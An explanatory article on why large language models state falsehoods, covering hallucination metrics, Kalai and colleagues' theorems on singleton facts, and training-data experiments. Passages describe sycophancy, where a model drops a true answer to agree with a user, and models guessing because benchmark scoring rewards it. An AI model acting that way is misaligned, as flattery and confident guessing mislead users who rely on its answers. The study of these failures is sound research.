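# Factual accuracy of large language models: how training data, fine-tuning and user demand affect whether answers are true

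## How language models produce statements of fact, and how errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them factual questions, such as when a law took effect, what a drug does or who holds an office. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but a false answer usually reads as fluently as a true one, and nothing in it prompts the reader to check. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models but that the problem persists even in the most advanced ones.

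### Where truth enters the process

A language model starts as a network whose numerical settings, called weights, are random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, style and the world. They hold facts about the world because facts help with prediction. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France will complete more sentences correctly. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can later state from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

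Nothing in pretraining checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no true-or-false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. Developers can select better documents, but training still rewards the model for matching the text, whether it is an encyclopedia entry or a hoax. When the finished model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software does not always choose the most probable one. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes how ChatGPT can pick at random among the most likely candidates to imitate the variety of human writing. The same question can therefore get different answers at different times.

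A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant. Developers may train it on example answers, or have it produce its own answers and reward the good ones. In preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward the answers that people prefer, or that a second model trained to imitate people's ratings scores highly. Fine-tuning mostly promotes truth indirectly, because example answers are only as true as their writers made them, and ratings reward truth only as far as raters can recognize it. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, a program can check the answer and reward correctness directly. Accuracy is also only one of the aims of fine-tuning. Pantsar and Fabry list it alongside well-formed language and the avoidance of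 harmful output.

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from the web or a company's files when a user asks a question, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval can supply facts that are too recent or too obscure to be stored in the model's weights. It does not verify the answer, but it gives the reader something to check the answer against.

Developers systematically compare a model's answers with the truth mainly in testing, when they run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Testing does not change the model's weights, but the scores influence which models and training methods developers keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing and so helps preserve the errors that fine-tuning should remove.

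### How an answer comes to be false

False answers have several origins, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The best-known kind of error is invention, in which a model that never learned a fact produces something that looks like it. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" traded on the New York Stock Exchange, whose initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues give the correct answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three declined to answer or asked for context.

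A model can also learn a falsehood from its training text. People have wrongly written for decades that humans use only ten percent of their brains, and a model that repeats the claim has predicted that text well.

Some wrong answers were correct when the training text was written. If that text ends in May and the prime minister resigns in June, a model without retrieval will keep naming the former prime minister.

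A model can also make errors about a document it has been given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about a company whose quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The summary states the revenue correctly but says the company exceeded expectations. More knowledge of the world would not have prevented this error, because the article contained everything the summary needed.

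Finally, a model may abandon a true answer when the user disagrees. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, get the answer "Canberra", and object that it is surely Sydney. The model then apologizes and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

Errors often have more than one of these causes. In their literature survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or in the use of the finished model, and stress that the categories overlap. A made-up acronym, for example, may result partly from a gap in the data, partly from fine-tuning that favored answering, and partly from the random choice of a token.

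A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether the model lacked the fact or failed to produce it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose testing this by rephrasing the question without adding hints. If some version gets the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. They tried 30 paraphrases of each question, along with different instructions and randomness settings, and found that the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

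The distinction matters in practice. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. However, their count of confabulations is an upper limit, because an untried phrasing might have produced the right answer.

Whether an answer counts as false also depends on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it as true. Answers to questions of fact are judged against the world, but a test of answers written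 from supplied documents has to specify whether to judge them against the documents or the world.

### What the measures measure

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 20, for example by replying "I don't know". Declining to answer is called abstention.

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here 60%. An abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, here 60 − 20 = 40, so abstentions count as zero. The model attempted 80 questions and got 75% of them right.

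These numbers can move in opposite directions. The table sets that model beside three other invented ones.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 40 | 75% |
| The same model, guessing instead of declining | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 100% | 30 | 65% |
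| A better-informed model that never declines | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 90 | 95% |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | n/a |

Guessing raises the second model's accuracy by five points but adds fifteen false statements. The better-informed model has the worst possible hallucination rate, even though only five of its hundred answers are false. The model that always declines to answer has a perfect hallucination rate but is useless. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, rather than declining, when it does not have the right one. A reader also needs to know how often the model lacks the right answer.

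The net score combines them by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues point out that this threshold does not suit every purpose, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored.

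*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The first model in the table got 60 of its 80 attempted answers right, so it would be perfectly calibrated on them if it gave each one 75% confidence. But that uniform confidence wouldn't help identify the 20 wrong answers. Identifying them requires *discrimination*, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

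A well-calibrated model can still give many false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error, while one that was always right but had 0% confidence would have the maximum.

Published "hallucination rates" should be compared with care because they do not all use the same denominator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong, partial and declined responses. OpenAI has used the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 75% by OpenAI's definition and 99% by that of Artificial Analysis.

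Journalists sometimes confuse the two. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for one Gemini model, and defined the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. If the 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, about 40% of its answers were wrong. This reading is almost certainly right, because subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the overall score of 13 that the article also reports.

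Errors in long answers can fairly be counted per claim or per response, because one response may contain a dozen claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with earlier models, shows both rates on one axis labeled "Hallucination Rate". In the same output from the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

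### The dispute over the word

The term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean a false statement about the world.

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". *Confabulation* (2024) presents the case for replacing it with "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts given without intent to deceive. This term does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, and its supporters consider it more considerate toward people with mental illness. But its meaning is no more settled. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however the question is rephrased, while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic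 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to arbitrary answers that contradict one another when the same question is asked repeatedly.

Others prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that the word fits even when the output is true, because nothing in the production of the text checks its truth. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits less well once developers have rewarded a model for correct answers. Experiments are needed to determine how far fine-tuning increases or reduces the indifference. One such study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports an increase after preference training.

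The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, compares a language model to a student who fills in every blank on an exam because wrong answers aren't penalized. Pantsar and Fabry reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", and prefer "mistakes". They think a metaphor fails if the two things it compares are too dissimilar, if it is unclear which features of one correspond to which features of the other, or if the thing used as the explanation is itself obscure.

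"Hallucination", the usual term in the literature, here means a plausible false statement presented as fact, without a warning that it may be wrong. It implies nothing about perception or experience. An answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" is not a hallucination under this definition, even if it is false. Researchers often don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most benchmarks don't make the distinction either, because they have no separate category for hedged answers.

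### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical results can show which errors a model of any size must make under stated assumptions, but not how closely a commercial chatbot meets those assumptions. The best evidence about what causes errors comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on different data, or fine-tune them differently, and compare the answers. Because these experiments are expensive, researchers usually run them on smaller models than the ones the public uses. Related experiments test whether a model's stated or internal confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

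Benchmarks of released models measure how often current systems are wrong on a fixed set of questions and whether newer ones guess less. They rarely show why, because developers keep most details of their training private. Studies of users test whether people want cautious answers and can recognize accurate ones, which also affects the models because preference training uses such judgments. Evidence from search, customer service and education comes closest to ordinary use. It can show which errors reach people and what effects they have, though the model is only one of several possible causes.

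## Theory: why a model trained on true text still makes false statements

Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they would make false statements even if that text contained no errors. For error-free text, they derive a minimum rate at which a model that predicts the text well will still produce false statements. They released the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Two of the four authors, Kalai and Vempala, had already proved a simpler version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

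The proof treats a model as something that assigns a probability to every possible text, so it applies to any neural network design, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. One can convert any set of probabilities for whole texts into probabilities for each next word, and back. The proof does not rely on the explanation people sometimes give for hallucination, that a model writing word by word has to continue with some date once it has begun "Adam Kalai was born on".

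### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the seemingly easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They divide all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, into valid texts (V) and errors (E), with "I don't know" counted as valid. They then imagine a test in which a classifier has to label each item as valid or an error. Half the items come from the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random.

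Any language model can serve as this classifier without further training. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper links the model's score on this test to what it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

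The factor of two comes from comparing how often errors appear in the test with how often the model writes them. Suppose first that the classifier accepts some errors. Half the test is spread evenly over |E| errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts only statements that the model writes with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes each accepted error at least twice as often as it occurs in the test.

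If the classifier rejects some valid texts, those texts make up half as large a share of the test as of the training text. A calibrated model gives the low-probability texts the same total probability as they have in the training text. Each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a little of this total, at most |V|/|E|, and errors must account for the rest.

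In an invented example, a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, which gives 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones, and makes no other mistakes. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of all items. The theorem doubles that 10% and subtracts |V|/|E|, here 0.3%, so at least 19.7% of what the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because the model guesses a fifth of the time and one guess in 365 is right.

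The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For true-or-false questions, it is large enough to make the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The term δ matters more. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text. In the example both are 80%, so δ is zero. A different model could repeat the 800 birthdays it had learned and never mention the other 200 people. It would make no errors, but it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of the training text. Then δ would be 20%, and the bound would fall to zero. So a model with gaps in its knowledge can avoid errors, but only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

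Pretraining discourages that departure. The usual training loss for a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the second model's loss would be infinite as soon as the source mentioned one of the 200 missing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument, which considers multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling so that the total is still one. As that factor starts to move away from one, the loss changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, training could still easily lower the loss with a small adjustment of this kind.

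Some evidence suggests that real pretrained models behave this way. OpenAI's preprint reprints a test of GPT-4 in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem requires calibration of freely written statements, which is different from calibration on a multiple-choice test.

### Facts that appear only once

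The theorem doesn't specify which statements a model will misclassify. OpenAI compares the problem to labeling pet photos. If people label millions of photos "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to label new ones reliably. If they label each photo with the pet's birthday instead, no program can learn to do this, however advanced, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, as the "cat" and "dog" labels do, but facts such as birthdays don't.

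Kalai and colleagues call such patternless facts arbitrary. In their formal version, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so a model can learn only the answers that appear in its training text. The error rate then depends on how often questions concern facts missing from that text.

Training data don't directly show what they are missing, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how much is missing. The probability that the next example will be something new, called the missing mass, is roughly the share of existing examples that appear exactly once. We can see why by removing a random example from the data and treating it as the next to arrive. It is new to the remaining data exactly when it was the only one of its kind.

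The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. If it is 20% for birthdays, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

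They derive this from the classification test. Because the unseen answers are independent of everything in the training data, one can imagine someone drawing them after training has ended. On those questions the classifier can do no better than a coin flip. If 20% of questions are unseen, it misclassifies about 10% of the items, and Theorem 1 doubles that to 20%. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, includes some corrections:

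error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the 20% becomes 19%.

The bound is also nearly the best possible. The proof, in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' paper, uses a procedure that memorizes every fact in the data and answers all other questions at random. This procedure is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. It correctly answers questions about birthdays that appear once, so the theorem does not imply errors on those. Its errors concern people whose birthdays never appear, and the singletons serve only to estimate how many such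 people there are.

Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

Even a collection the size of the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest the unremarkable contents of public meeting notes, or a post about who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows, so more text of the same kind may not help. Adding "I don't know" answers to the text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model declines to answer only as often as the text does, which may be much less often than the model lacks the answer.

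Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton prediction on models simple enough to control completely. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, varying how often individual facts were repeated. The models generated each item in a statement based on the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50% of output.

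Errors rose with the singleton rate, as predicted, but only about half as fast as they would if a 20% singleton rate meant a 20% error rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. But the singleton rate alone is a poor guide to the number of errors. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that they tested only the general relationship.

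They found an effect in the same direction when they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, both older and much smaller models, on made-up biographies. They also tried miscalibrating the models on purpose by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in the smallest T5 model, without reducing its accuracy when prompted for single facts. In GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. These experiments used fine-tuning, whereas the theorem is about pretraining. The journal's listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves.

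### Errors about facts that the data contain

A model can also misclassify statements because it represents the subject badly, however much data it has. The textbook example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences for it to finish, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", where the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time.

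Letter counting is a more recent case. OpenAI's preprint reports that in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one. Language models receive text as tokens, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, so they do not directly see the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, so V3's error was not due to a lack of text about DeepSeek.

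Invented book and article references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers publicize their work, so a typical title appears on web pages, CVs and in several indexes. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretrained models to invent references. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does, which is plausible but conjectural. Their theory measures how poorly a model suits its task by the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of its weights could achieve, and they calculate this for the trigram model, not for a modern one. Until that rate is measured for modern models, almost any error that the singleton rate doesn't explain can be attributed to a poor model.

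Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors that missing knowledge doesn't explain. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar candidates, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many of the errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

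Hu and colleagues think that frequent associations in the training text lead models to overlook the detail that decides the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which would make sense for most errands at that distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. The singleton theorem does not apply to such errors.

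### Why guessing wins on most tests

Fine-tuning could in principle remove the guesses that pretraining produces, by training the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. This has only partly worked, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to scoring.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. As long as a question has a right answer, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer, even if it is probably wrong. A model that guessed at 365,000 unknown birthdays would score about 1,000 points more than a model that declined to answer, but it would also make about 364,000 false statements.

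The same holds for a model that can search the web whenever the search fails to settle the question. Better models won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so a model should answer only if

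*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty, the threshold is zero. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, answering them all scores on average 60 − 40 = 20 points with a penalty of 1, but 60 − 120 = −60 points with a penalty of 3. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, answering again improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

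A model can follow this rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. Open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues tried on four released models, specify the penalty, but the model still has to make that estimate itself.

The proof is correct, but it concerns the best way to take a test, not whether such tests caused today's models to guess. That causal explanation is credible, because only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gives any credit for "I don't know". But preference training rewards answers that people like, which may not be the ones that score best on a benchmark, and the proof cannot separate its influence from that of the benchmarks.

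### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. They use diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions. They then define the "truth" so that the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

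This result is strong in some respects. It holds even for models with unlimited computing time and as many correct training examples as needed, advantages that real models lack. It also applies to any future model that is a computer program, regardless of scale.

But Xu and colleagues fix the models first and then choose the correct answers so that those models fail. They show that no single training procedure can succeed for every possible set of correct answers. This doesn't show that models must fail on birthdays or drug doses. Their definition of hallucination is also very broad. Each question has exactly one correct output, and any other output counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the model can't answer the question.

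Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that the probability of failure matters more than the number of questions a model fails on. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers for which every possible model gets infinitely many questions wrong. But the probability that anyone asks one of those questions can still be tiny. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million words long, and nobody asks them.

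Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that failures in practice come from the data or the algorithm. This seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is less reassuring for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because "enough" data would have to include those that no document records.

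Kalai and Vempala's theorem matters more in practice because it gives a rate of error on ordinary facts. Despite their paper's title, they write that the theorem should "*not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable." It applies to calibrated models, and fine-tuning can make a model less calibrated.

OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning pretrained models before fine-tuning. As a counterexample, it describes a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but by Theorem 1 it must be badly calibrated. Declining to answer doesn't require great ability. OpenAI notes that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, whereas a model with some knowledge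 of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Giving up calibration is not enough to eliminate hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) found that, in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never produces a statement that was absent from its training data. True statements are rare among all possible ones, and the setting assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so almost any new statement is false. More training data doesn't change this for a model that continues to produce new statements.

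The result doesn't apply to the database-and-calculator system because that assumption fails there. Arithmetic follows rules, so the calculator can produce sums that nobody has written down and get them all right. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their setting has no notion of meaning, and that feedback on whether statements are true might let a model say new things without hallucinating. Their result therefore seriously limits what a model can say about unrecorded birthdays, but only weakly limits it on anything it can work out or look up.

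All the statistical bounds also assume that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the data, in the same proportions, which limits how well the bounds apply to chatbots. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to lead to more false statements, and errors in the data probably do. But people may ask mostly about well-known things, and their questions would then involve far fewer unseen facts than the training text would suggest.

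A model can in principle avoid all false statements, because it can decline every question. The database-and-calculator system avoids errors by refusing nearly everything people would want to ask. None of these theorems establishes how many correct answers a general-purpose assistant would lose by declining whenever it was unsure.

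## Experiments on training data

The singleton theorem concerns facts that are absent from a model's training data, but models also get many facts wrong that are in the data. To find out why, researchers compare a model's answers with its training text. They either count how often a fact appears in that text or write the text themselves.

### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied models whose training text is public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the count includes every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

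BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents matched, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. When the researchers read 300 matching documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matching documents may include only three or four that state the fact.

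People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. To test the effect of frequency directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that matched any of them (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents. On the rarest questions, the two models did about equally badly and were seldom correct. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop.

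Larger versions of BLOOM did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. (Their introduction mentions 10¹⁵.) They didn't expect more web text to help much either, because the five text collections they compared covered the same facts in similar proportions.

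Frequency still matters in newer models with public training data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions a person or thing, and with how often it uses the exact name in the question. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a test of the small open model nanochat, accuracy more than doubled between the rarest answers and the most frequent ones. An even smaller version showed no such pattern, perhaps because it had too little capacity to memorize facts. However, *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts during training, found that frequency alone did not determine which ones a model learned or forgot.

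Retrieval makes accuracy depend less on how often a fact appears in the training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a keyword search, accuracy rose at every frequency, especially for rare facts.

### How the text words a fact

A model can memorize a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people, so the model could not have read about them elsewhere. They gave each person a six-sentence biography containing randomly chosen details. They trained a small model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

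One of the invented people is Anya Briar Forger. Her biography gives her birth date (October 2, 1996), then her birthplace (Princeton), university (MIT), subject (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and place of work (Menlo Park). If she is in the half left out of the fine-tuning, the model correctly continues with "Meta Platforms" when given her biography up to that point, but almost always fails when asked which company she worked for. Over all six kinds of question, the model answered only 9.7% correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography.

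To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. Immediately after the name, the classifier did no better than chance. After the birthplace, university and subject, it was still right only about 2% of the time, but at the word just before the employer it was almost always right. They concluded that the model had linked the employer to the preceding details rather than to Anya, as if it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta. A question that contains only her name doesn't supply those details.

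Varying the training text largely solved the problem:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person in the same wording, shuffled order | 70% |
| Five per person in different wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

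With the most varied text, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name. A larger model that read the single biographies 1,350 times, without this variety, still failed on nearly all the questions. This makes the results on frequency harder to interpret, because a fact that appears in 10,000 web documents probably appears in many different wordings, so counting documents measures both repetition and variety.

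Varied text about some people also made the model more accurate about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the original people still had only one biography each. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia text instead did not help. In another experiment, they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, and accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with a single biography per person.

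These models were hundreds of times smaller than BLOOM and were trained only on biographies and questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. Even so, 9.7% is not an estimate for any chatbot, because web text about well-known people is already varied. The result is more relevant to facts that appear in one standard wording, such as those in an official register entry that other sites copy word for word.

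### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly what text their models were trained on. Developers of commercial models keep their training text private, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used facts from Wikipedia, which these models were probably trained on. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 of these facts and graded more than four million responses.

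To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the graded responses to either task were correct. They then asked four questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the text and two in reverse. For example, a direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it passed on all four questions.

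The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had missed 23%.

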